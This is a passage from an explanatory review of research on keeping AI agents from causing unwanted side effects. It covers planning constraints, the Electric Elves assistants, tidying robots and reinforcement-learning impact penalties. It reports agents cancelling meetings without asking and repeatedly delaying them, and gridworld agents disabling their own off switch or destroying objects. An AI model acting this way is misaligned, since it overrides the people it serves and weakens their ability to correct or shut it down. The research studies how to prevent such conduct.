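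The designer can deduct points for compressing a file in use, but then has to decide how many, and how this compares with losing a file or leaving the disk full. With a utility function, the designer therefore has to decide how bad each outcome is instead of what to forbid. This is worth the effort when losses have to be traded against one another. But it requires at least as much knowledge of what people want as listing forbidden changes does, and nobody has already worked out a number for most of the ways a plan can go wrong.

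### Users who wrote their own constraints

Weld and Etzioni also doubted that designers could make simple reactive agents safe by carefully engineering their behaviour, partly because users differ in what they consider harm and each would need a different agent. Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, replied to their call with a system that let users add their own constraints. The system grew out of the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each assistant, called Friday, worked for one person and could reschedule meetings, order lunch, volunteer its user for presentations and post the user's location on a web page.

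Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what went wrong with the first version. Each Friday learned from examples what its user preferred and when the user wanted to make the decision personally. If it asked and got no answer within five minutes, it acted on its own. Four of its errors stood out:

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
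- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The repeated delays are the clearest example of a side effect. The assistant correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't cover the nuisance to everyone else waiting for the meeting.

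The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a model of possible states, actions, probabilities and numerical rewards from which a program can compute the best action in each state. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states. Its reward function, which serves as a utility function, included a value for the meeting itself and penalties for rescheduling, keeping people waiting and interrupting the user. To prevent another series of delays, the designers made the rescheduling penalty infinite from the fourth time onward, in effect adding a prohibition to the utility function at a threshold they had to choose.

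The penalty the designers set for rescheduling also influenced how often people got to decide for themselves. When the researchers varied it, the assistant was most likely to ask its user at intermediate values. At low values, a mistake did little damage, so the assistant could act alone, and at high values it could confidently decide not to reschedule.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the four errors did not recur after the change of method. They credit the penalties in the reward function, which penalized a mistaken cancellation heavily enough that the assistant asked first, and favored one long delay over many short ones.

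Pynadath and Tambe still wanted users to be able to add rules, because people often know more about their own habits than the designer does. Most users could not express this knowledge as rewards and probabilities, and an assistant might need an arbitrarily large number of interactions to learn it. The researchers therefore introduced four types of constraint that let a user forbid or require a state or an action. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required the assistant to ask them before acting in certain situations, such as when they were in their offices at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer.

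The assistant's policy must give forbidden states a probability of zero and required states a probability of one. To ensure this, the program works backward from the forbidden states. If a user rules out meetings at noon, the assistant may not delay an 11:45 meeting by fifteen minutes. If the constraints rule out every action in some state, that state also becomes forbidden, and so does any action that might lead to it. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm enforces the constraints correctly.

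These constraints can express things that dont-disturb cannot, such as a duty to ask. But they do not compare later states with the starting state, so they lack dont-disturb's guarantee of consistency. If a user both forbids and requires the same state, the assistant has no acceptable policy.

Users entered their constraints by choosing values for features such as the time of the meeting, so a constraint could only refer to features the designers had put in the model. The model left out some of the system's effects on people. Some users started coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their assistants decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because the assistants tracked them and posted their locations on the web. The reward function for meetings had no term for privacy. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later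 review of the project, includes privacy and the social norms of office life among its main lessons.

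## Tidiness conditions, 1994 to 2023: change what you need, then put it back

A program that prints compressed files has to uncompress them first. If the designer forbids it to ever make compressed(f) false, it can't print them. If the designer doesn't protect that fact, the disk gradually fills up with uncompressed files. Weld and Etzioni proposed the restore constraint for such cases. It lets the planner make a condition false along the way, but the condition should hold again when the plan ends. They called an agent tidy if it hangs up the phone, closes drawers and returns utensils to their place.

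### What a restore constraint requires

The designer writes restore(C), where C is a logical sentence of the same kind as in dont-disturb. For the printing program, the constraint is restore(compressed(f)). In the same notation as before, with Wₙ for the world at the end of the plan and G for the goal, the plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

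Every instance of C that is true at the start must be true at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. For example, C could be the condition that a file is compressed. If a user asks the program to uncompress letter.txt, the goal requires that file to be uncompressed, so the planner doesn't have to compress it again. It also doesn't have to compress files that were already uncompressed at the start.

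Weld and Etzioni rank restore constraints below the goal, so they want the agent to obey an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed. Their formula doesn't make this exception. An order to print a letter entails nothing about compression, so a plan that prints the letter and leaves it uncompressed breaks the constraint as defined. Their planner may still return that plan if it finds no way to recompress the letter.

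This ranking removes half of the dilemma. Because the goal overrides all restore constraints, a designer could place them on every fact and its negation without making any task unsolvable, whereas a blanket ban rules out every plan for an unfinished task. The difficulty then is deciding which constraints the planner should break when it can't satisfy them all.

### Printing a compressed file

Weld and Etzioni divide planning into two phases. In the first, the planner ignores tidiness and looks for a plan that reaches the goal and obeys the dont-disturb constraints. If the goal is to print a compressed letter, the plan is to uncompress the letter and then print it.

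In the second phase, the planner checks the effects of each of these actions against the restore constraints, using the same violation test as for dont-disturb. Uncompressing makes compressed(letter.txt) false. Since that fact was true at the start, the planner adds it as a clean-up goal and achieves it with a compress action. Printing needs the letter to be uncompressed, so ordinary threat detection puts the new action after the printing, and the finished plan is uncompress, print, compress.

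Cleaning up can make a new mess. For example, wiping a kitchen counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore also tests the actions it adds in the second phase. It can plan to sweep the floor afterwards or to catch the crumbs as they fall. If it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

Weld and Etzioni point out that this procedure can fail. Suppose two actions, Ax and Ay, would each achieve the goal, but Ax makes a mess that no other action can clean up, while Ay makes none. The planner may choose Ax in the first phase, which ignores tidiness, and then have to give up on cleaning up in the second. For example, a robot that has to enter a locked room might break a window even though it has a key. The planner could revise its first plan whenever a clean-up goal fails, but it might have to search through every possible way of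 reaching the original goal.

### Whether most actions are reversible

The failure did not occur in the cases Weld and Etzioni investigated. Their software agent could search old mail files for a message and then compress the files again. They gave two reasons why tidying is often easy.

Planning the clean-up should usually be manageable, for two reasons. The first is that most actions are reversible. Compressing a file undoes uncompressing it, and a few actions clean up most messes in a kitchen. People have also made many environments easier to clean up, for instance by installing dishwashers or writing software with reversible commands. The second reason, a conjecture, is that clean-up goals rarely interfere with one another, so the planner can usually achieve them in any order without undoing its earlier work. Where both hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the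 original plan. But a planner with an unachievable clean-up goal might search forever.

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to test the first reason. For a given action, their program searches for a plan that restores every fact that was true before the action. The plan may take several steps and depend on the circumstances. In one test problem, an aircraft that has flown from one city to another can return to its original state by refuelling, flying back and refuelling again.

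They applied the test to 35 sets of problems from planning competitions. In nine, every action passed a simple check that a single further action could restore whatever the first had removed. In 17 others, the program proved that many actions could not always be repaired. Some of these are puzzles like Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, so they are a poor guide to kitchens. The proofs also covered some states that can never arise. In one set of problems, many actions failed the test even though every action can be undone in practice.

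The results for ordinary software were closer to what Weld and Etzioni expected. Of 35 operations for managing servers in Amazon's cloud, the program found that all but one could be undone completely. The exception was creating a group of servers that grows and shrinks automatically, and even then the program could restore every fact that had been true before.

These results depend on which facts the description includes. Daum and colleagues note that many cloud operations require a server to stop and restart, which may overwrite settings that an administrator can't recover through the same interface. The test can detect this loss only if the description includes those settings. Restore constraints, like the tape rule, have the same limitation.

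A designer could also restrict the first phase to reversible actions. Daum and colleagues mention a planner for autonomous spacecraft that had to reserve irreversible actions for repairing failures. The restriction would lead the robot to use its key instead of breaking the window, but it would also exclude every plan for a task that uses something up.

### The disk under restoration

In the disk example, the designer can ask for every file to end up present and at its original size by writing restore(exists(f)) and restore(¬compressed(f)). If the planner satisfies both for all three files, they again take up 40 units. With the 55 units the planner can't touch, usage is back at 95, so no plan is both successful and tidy. Adding actions to decompress files and fetch them back from tape would not help, because the restored files would take up the same space as before.

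The exemption for changes that the goal demands doesn't apply either. Usage can be under 90 with old.tar still on the disk, as long as another file has been removed or has shrunk, and the same is true of each of the other files. The goal therefore requires a change to some file, but not to any particular one, and the formula exempts only particular changes.

The two-phase planner still returns a plan. In the first phase it may delete server.log, which the tape rule allows. In the second, it adds exists(server.log) as a clean-up goal, finds no way to achieve it and abandons it. If it deletes old.tar instead, it abandons the clean-up goal for that file. The file that is lost therefore depends on a choice the planner makes before it adds any clean-up goals.

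Searching for the plan that breaks the fewest restore constraints would produce ties, as counting changed facts did, because deleting old.tar and deleting server.log each break one constraint.

Restoration works for printing because uncompressing the file is only a means, and the page stays printed after the planner compresses the file again. In the disk example, the deletion itself lowers usage, so reversing it would also undo the goal.

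### Eggs, and harm before the end

The omelette raises the same difficulty as the disk. Suppose the designer writes restore(whole(e)) for the twelve eggs in a kitchen. An omelette requires broken eggs, but the goal doesn't entail that egg 3 in particular is broken, so the exemption doesn't cover any of the eggs. The planner breaks some, can't make them whole again and abandons the clean-up goals, as it would if its first plan broke all twelve.

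Weld and Etzioni suggested marking valuable resources as min-consume, which would prevent this, but they did not define the term formally. A planner that took it literally could make a one-egg omelette for four people unless the goal specified the omelette's size. A designer who marked both eggs and butter would also have to say how much extra butter the planner may use to save an egg.

Min-consume suits eggs because one egg is usually as good as another, which isn't true of the files on the disk.

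A restore constraint also does not restrict what happens before the plan ends. Suppose the program needs space for a large temporary job, so it compresses server.log and decompresses it afterwards. The file is restored, but the colleague's program may have crashed while trying to write to it. Similarly, the road-mending robot could satisfy a restore constraint about a clear highway by moving the steamroller away at the end, after blocking traffic all day.

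The designer can use dont-disturb for conditions that must hold throughout, but then has to decide, for each condition, whether a temporary violation is acceptable. A robot may leave a drawer open while it cooks. It may also leave the freezer open for a minute but not for an hour, and neither dont-disturb nor a tidiness condition can express that time limit.

### Who decides what tidy means

Restore constraints treat the starting state as tidy. They are of little use to a robot that has to tidy a room where the toys start out on the floor, because restoring the starting state would leave them there. Weld and Etzioni noticed a related problem, which is that an agent that cleans up after people might put things away while someone is still using them.

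Someone therefore has to tell the robot where things belong. Earlier systems required a person to specify a place for every object, or learned general rules by averaging over many people. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) objected in *TidyBot* that the first approach is tedious and the second ignores how much people differ. One person keeps shirts in a drawer, another keeps them on a shelf, and a third hangs them in a closet.

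Their robot, also called TidyBot, starts from a few examples typed in by its user, who might specify that a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, and that a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies the rule to objects the user never mentioned, such as a beige shirt. The rule also gives the robot's image classifier a short list of categories to look for. The robot drives to the nearest object on the floor, classifies it, and places or tosses it into the appropriate container, repeating this until it finds no more objects.

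Wu and colleagues tested the language model on 96 written scenarios, each with its own preferences and two to five places to put objects. The table gives the model's accuracy on objects that were not among the examples.

| What the language model received | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| no examples, only its common sense | 45.6% |
| the examples, without summarising them first | 78.5% |
| the examples, which it first summarised as a rule | 91.2% |
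| a rule written by a person | 97.5% |

The model, a variant of GPT-3, is now several generations old, but its common-sense placements were generally reasonable. They failed because they did not match what the particular person wanted. A better model might guess more people's habits correctly, but it can't satisfy two people with opposite habits with the same guess. The summaries sometimes lost distinctions that mattered, for example by merging "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers".

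The physical robot put 85.0 per cent of 240 objects in the right place. The language model chose correctly for every object that the overhead camera had located, so the errors came from seeing and handling things.

Real preferences were harder to learn. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictures of shelves, fridges and cabinets, six times each. A version of TidyBot chose the same place as the user for 44 per cent of objects. A new system, which used several of a user's earlier arrangements and allowed an object more than one proper place, reached 59 per cent. Both used GPT-4, now also an old model. TidyBot's drop from 91 per cent is partly due to the test, which gave it only one randomly chosen earlier arrangement.

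It is also partly due to the users, whose arrangements varied more than the written rules of earlier tests. The same person might put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, so a mismatch with one arrangement is not always a mistake. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 other people to judge the results. The judges tolerated most variations but objected to irrelevant objects in places with a specific purpose, such as the vegetable drawer of a fridge.

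Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, raised the figure on the same data to 61 per cent. They trained a small model on each user's past arrangements and consulted a language model only when its prediction was uncertain. They also criticised earlier systems for assuming that every object must go somewhere. In a second test, which included objects that should be left out of the arrangement, their system identified 47 per cent of those objects, compared with 22 per cent for a system that used only a language model. A language model generated the households in that test, so the figures may not hold for real ones.

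Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, tried to state the standard explicitly. They used four criteria: whether an object fits the space, is easy to reach if people use it often, is near related things, and is where most people would expect it. A planner using these criteria produced arrangements close to those of the study's participants, but it relied on the participants' own preferences.

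A household can also write its standard down. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, includes a tidying task in which a "household memory" specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. The robot should leave objects already in the right place undisturbed. The memory gives the robot a complete standard, but in a real home somebody would have to supply it and keep it up to date.

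*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) has the robot collect this information by asking questions. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot, and while they handle a cup, the robot might ask whose it is or what they usually drink from it. In a study with 18 people, participants found it easier to know what they still had to teach when the robot asked questions, but their overall workload did not fall significantly. Eleven ranked being asked during the task as their first choice, though some participants found the questions interrupted them and some preferred to answer after tidying.

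## Penalties on change in learning agents, 2016 to 2022

Weld and Etzioni's planner worked out the effects of its actions from a description someone had written. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) instead learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number the designer assigns to what happens. The reward function replaces the goal and leaves out just as much. If the agent earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will learn to knock over a vase whenever this gets the box there sooner.

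"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists such side effects as one of five research problems. It argues that designers write "perform task X" when they mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The paper mentions the frame problem in a footnote but does not conclude that designers must write out every constraint. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. A designer could therefore reduce the reward for any change, without naming particular objects such as vases. A blanket ban on change rules out every plan, but a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. The designer still has to define how to measure the agent's changes to the environment and what to compare them with.

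### Why distance from the starting state fails

The simplest penalty measures how far the present state is from the starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive, because it would give the agent a reason to resist change from any source, including other people. If someone took a book off the shelf, the agent could reduce its penalty by putting it back. Restore constraints avoid this problem only because classical planning assumes that nobody but the planner changes anything.

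A penalty on change works better if it compares the world with how it would have been had the agent stayed passive. If a book would have come off the shelf anyway, the agent is not penalized for it. But passivity is hard to define, since a robot that abruptly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing with a policy already known to be safe, but someone has to supply that policy. The penalty also depends on how the state is described. A spinning fan changes constantly if the state includes the position of its blades, and not at all if the state only records that the fan is on.

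"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also discusses penalizing an agent's influence instead of the change it causes. One measure of influence is empowerment, which measures, in bits, how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent that can either press a button or leave it alone has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off the electricity to a million houses. A penalty on empowerment could also give an agent a reason to smash a vase, since it would then no longer have the option of smashing it later.

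### Lists of permitted changes

In 2018 Alexander Turner proposed whitelisting, in which the designer lists the effects an agent may have and penalises all others. The agent gives each object it sees a probability of belonging to each class, such as 80 per cent for a vase. After each action it compares the new probabilities with the old ones. Its reward falls in proportion to any probability that has moved from one class to another, unless the list permits that transition. The list can come from examples of acceptable changes, so the designer doesn't have to think of forbidding broken vases. If no example shows a vase turning into shards, that transition reduces the agent's reward.

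Turner tested the whitelist in 100 randomly generated grids of up to five by five squares, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. An agent using the whitelist completed every level without a side effect, as long as its classification of objects was not too noisy.

A class can be too coarse, though. A hard drive is still a hard drive after a powerful magnet has erased it, so the agent would incur no penalty. On the disk, "a file with a tape copy disappears" is the same transition for old.tar and server.log. Finer classes make the list longer. To let a robot repaint tiles, the designer would have to permit red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on. A program that generalized from a few of these might also infer from one permitted change of a traffic light that the reverse is permitted.

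Turner used the word "clingy" for agents that are penalized for a forbidden change no matter who causes it. Such an agent might minimize its penalty by putting everything breakable in storage where people can't reach it.

The robot in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) also works from a list of permitted changes, which it can ask the user to extend. If it can ask only one question, it uses minimax regret, choosing the question with the smallest worst-case loss, across everything the user might allow, compared with having asked something else. The paper reports that its method for choosing questions is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best heuristic known at the time. The robot still depends on the designer for the features and on the user for the answers.

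### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that needed neither a list nor hand-picked features. At each step their agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

which is the ordinary reward minus a penalty. The designer chooses the baseline s′, the measure of deviation d and the weight β. The weight does the work of a list of exemptions. An agent that walks around a vase gives up only a little reward, so the penalty for breaking it should prevail. An agent told to make an omelette would lose the whole reward by sparing the eggs, so the penalty for breaking them should not.

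One possible measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, for a world without chance, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The formula then gives the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

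This can be calculated by hand because the disk is so small. The program can reach all 54 states from the starting state, and because nothing else changes the disk, it stays in that state if the program does nothing. The last column adds two actions that the original example lacked, decompressing a file and fetching one back from tape.

| Plan | States still within reach | Penalty | Penalty with the two added actions |
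|---|---|---|---|
| compress server.log | 36 | 1/3 | 0 |
| compress thesis.tex and old.tar | 24 | 5/9 | 0 |
| delete old.tar | 18 | 2/3 | 0 |
| delete server.log | 18 | 2/3 | 0 |
| copy thesis.tex to tape, then delete it | 9 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| delete thesis.tex without a copy | 9 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

In the original example, compressing server.log has the lowest penalty, even though it may crash the colleague's program. The tape copy of the thesis makes no difference, because no action can read the tape. The measure works much better with the added actions. Destroying the author's only copy now has the highest penalty, without any rule about the tape. But four plans have a penalty of zero, and two of them interfere with the log.

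Krakovna and colleagues point out that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent might learn from human feedback. A large weight on states in which server.log is intact would solve the problem on the disk, but somebody would have to know that the colleague needs the log in order to set that weight.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested their choices in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. They scaled the results so that the desired behaviour scores 1 and the undesired behaviour scores 0.

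In the first test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8. With a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as the baseline, the agent scored 0 because it removed the dish to stop the person from irreversibly eating it. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, it scored close to 1.

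This inaction baseline failed in another world, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns reward for taking the vase off. Without the agent, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. An agent penalized for reversible changes as well as irreversible ones took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. That agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

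*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this stepwise baseline in a later version of their paper, and relative reachability did well in both worlds with it.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that moment. The agent therefore has to compare two simulated futures, one where it takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one where it skips that action too.

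Doing nothing can still be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. At any point, doing nothing would make the car crash and spill the coffee inside, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and they found it hard to define one that suits every task.

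The experiments also relied on people's judgement in choosing β. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance. They measured performance with a function, hidden from the agent, that included the designer's true preferences. This is a fair way to measure the best a penalty can achieve, but in a new environment nobody would have such a function to tune against. If they did, they could use it as the reward.

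### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replaced the reachability of states with the ability to earn other rewards, and called the method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the one for the task. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The sum measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing (∅). The denominator puts this change on a common scale, and λ is the weight.

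The auxiliary functions in the experiments assigned random numbers to states and were not based on anyone's wishes. Turner and colleagues expected them to work because most goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine can't make any of its products. If so, an agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also keep its ability to do what the designer wanted.

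Five gridworlds each tested for a different side effect. The agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation avoided all five. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back.

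Penalizing gains in ability as well as losses was meant to stop agents from disabling their off switch. An agent that can't be switched off is better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. The agents with such a penalty did disable it. Krakovna and colleagues object that penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

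The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model still disabled the switch, because it compared only the immediate effects of its actions.

Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary functions by default but found that five were enough, which supports their view that the abilities to pursue different goals depend on much the same things. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal square. Reaching it ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty was λ and the total reward was 1 − λ.

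They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. This is more practical than tuning against the designer's full preferences, since the designer only has to check whether the agent completes the task. But the first plan the agent carries out may still do harm. On the disk, if the penalty for compressing server.log is half that for deleting old.tar, the planner will compress the log as soon as λ is low enough.

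### A larger world

*Conservative Agency* used worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent can create and destroy cells, and a small disturbance can spread across the grid. *SafeLife 1.0* called side effects a large and unsolved problem, and said that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

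Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used the test, which has billions of states. They described avoiding side effects as a version of the frame problem and hoped that designers could one day specify only what an agent should do. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward, instead of choosing one by hand.

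The tasks were to build grey cells in marked places or remove red ones. Green patterns did not affect the reward, and the researchers counted damage to them as a side effect. The table compares the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| build grey cells | 28% | higher |
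| build among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| build while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

A simple penalty on distance from the starting state protected the green patterns better in two of the three tasks where little moved by itself, but it reduced the reward. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually received no reward, much as Amodei and colleagues' argument would suggest.

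A single automatically generated auxiliary reward prevented more than half of the damage in SafeLife's most chaotic task. That is impressive, but the agent still caused the rest of the damage, and Turner and colleagues evaluated it on the levels it had trained on. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving entirely. More auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds, so the results with four and eight in SafeLife surprised them. They called for work on interpreting what the auxiliary values represent.

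### Evidence in the state people left behind

Amodei and colleagues had argued that change is usually harmful because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used the same observation to infer which changes are harmful. If someone has been walking around a room for some time and the vase in the middle is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it. Shah and colleagues compared what a reward function omits to the frame axioms of a program, and aimed to infer the omitted part automatically.

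Their method describes Alice's wishes by a list of weights, θ, one for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she usually, but not always, acts in her own interest. The probability of finding the room in state s₀ is then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every history τ that could have ended in s₀. The program looks for the θ that makes the observed state most probable. It then adds these weights to the reward the designer specified, multiplied by a number that the researchers tuned.

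This worked in the room with the vase, as did the two penalties that Shah and colleagues tested for comparison, relative reachability and distance from the starting state. The methods differed elsewhere:

- In a room with a toy train, the agent with the distance penalty immediately broke the train so that it would stay in the same place. Shah and colleagues' agent gave no weight to the train's position, because wishes about it did not help to explain the state of the room.
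- When the train needed a new battery, both penalties counted fetching one as a side effect, and neither agent kept the train running unless the task reward asked for it. Shah and colleagues' agent saw that the train was running and one battery was gone, and replaced the next battery itself.
- With no specified reward at all, it inferred from a basket with two apples in it that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.
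- When a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, but on the robot's own route, the agent broke it. Alice would have left that vase intact whether she cared about it or not. Both penalties protected it.

General penalties on change discourage wanted changes along with unwanted ones, as the battery shows. An agent can tell the two apart by inferring what people want from how they have left things, but only where people have had a reason to choose. If a disk has been nearly full for months, a large file that nobody has deleted is probably one that somebody wants. A small file that nobody has had to think about gives no such evidence, even if it is somebody's only copy of a contract.

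Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah's method to make agents interfere with a changing world because it relies on the starting state, though the toy train is some evidence against this. They also objected that the method depends on features. Shah and colleagues had written these by hand, along with a full description of how the room works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models and reproduced a specific skill in simulated bodies from a single observed state.

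### How much specification a penalty saves

Krakovna and colleagues accept that listing disruptions can be enough in a narrow set of environments, but expect it to take too much human work as environments grow more varied. Turner and colleagues give a more detailed example, in which an agent learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. If the agent keeps what it learned as auxiliary goals for a new task, it will be penalized for anything that affects them. Previously, a designer would have had to specify a penalty for each such effect or correct the agent after each mistake.

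One auxiliary goal can replace many prohibitions, because it specifies a purpose and covers every effect that interferes with it, while a prohibition covers only the effect it names. In the disk example, the purpose might be that the colleague's program can write to its log. An agent with that auxiliary goal would be penalized for deleting or compressing the log, and also for filling the disk or revoking the program's access, which nobody had thought to forbid. The designer still has to know about the colleague's program. Random auxiliary goals don't require this knowledge, but on average they protect server.log no more than old.tar.

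The methods also needed to use less computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, or 2,916 pairs for the disk. Each additional file already on tape triples the number of states, so ten more would multiply the number of pairs by about 3.5 billion. Krakovna and colleagues proposed using a set of representative states instead, which a person or program would have to choose.

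A penalty on change also works only if the agent's model represents the damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the model it plans with omits the dirt. No comparison of states in that model would reveal the harm. The paper proposes letting the robot learn from users' feedback, or having people change the environment, for instance by rolling up the rug first.

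Some tasks also consist largely of side effects. A critic of whitelisting gave the example of an agent told to make money, which could sell useful gadgets or gadgets that catch fire. Either would change a great deal. To choose between them, the agent needs a detailed idea of what its user wants, and with that it would hardly need a separate penalty on change. Turner replied that the penalty was a second line of defence, like an off switch, in case the agent's idea of what people want was wrong. This use is sensible, but it assumes that somebody has first tried to specify what matters.

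### A goal that arrives later

By 2020 there were methods for penalizing change but no agreed statement of the problem they solved. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli proposed one in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). In their formulation, the agent starts with only a probability distribution over the goals a person might have, and the person later reveals the true one. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an empty restaurant that doesn't know what its future customers will order, so it should prepare for a range of likely orders.

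If the person has the same chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the agent should act, until then, as though its reward in state s were

(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)].

E is the average over possible goals R, and V_R(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from state s if R turned out to be the true goal. The agent therefore weighs the reward it gets now against the reward it could still get if its goal were corrected. On this account, a side effect is harmful to the extent that it reduces what the agent could later achieve.

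Turner and colleagues rearranged the formula into a task reward minus a penalty and found that the weight λ corresponds to p/(1 − p). If the person is as likely as not to speak up at the next step, the weight is 1. If the chance is one in a hundred, it is 1/99. (The paper states that the weight grows without limit as p approaches zero, but it shrinks to zero. An agent that may have to wait forever for the true goal should pursue the best estimate it has.)

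They then tested attainable utility preservation in two of the earlier gridworlds, revealing the goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 random goals, the agent with the penalty did better than one without it 78 per cent of the time in the world with the crate, but only 49 per cent of the time in the world with the person. They could not explain the difference. In both worlds, the agent with the penalty did far better than the other when the revealed goal was the designer's real one, and only slightly worse when it was the exact opposite.

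This account gives the weight a meaning, but the designer must instead provide a distribution over goals and an estimate of when the correction will come. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is hard to specify, and that choosing a baseline and deciding whether to penalize gains remain "more of an art than a science".

The example of the colleague's log doesn't fit this account well, because losing server.log harms the colleague today even if nobody ever gives the disk-cleaning program another order. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general objection that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own future options, while the people the agent affects may need different ones. The paper's own method first limits the agent to actions that are acceptable for those people, and uses an objective only to choose among them.

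### Reuse in 2026

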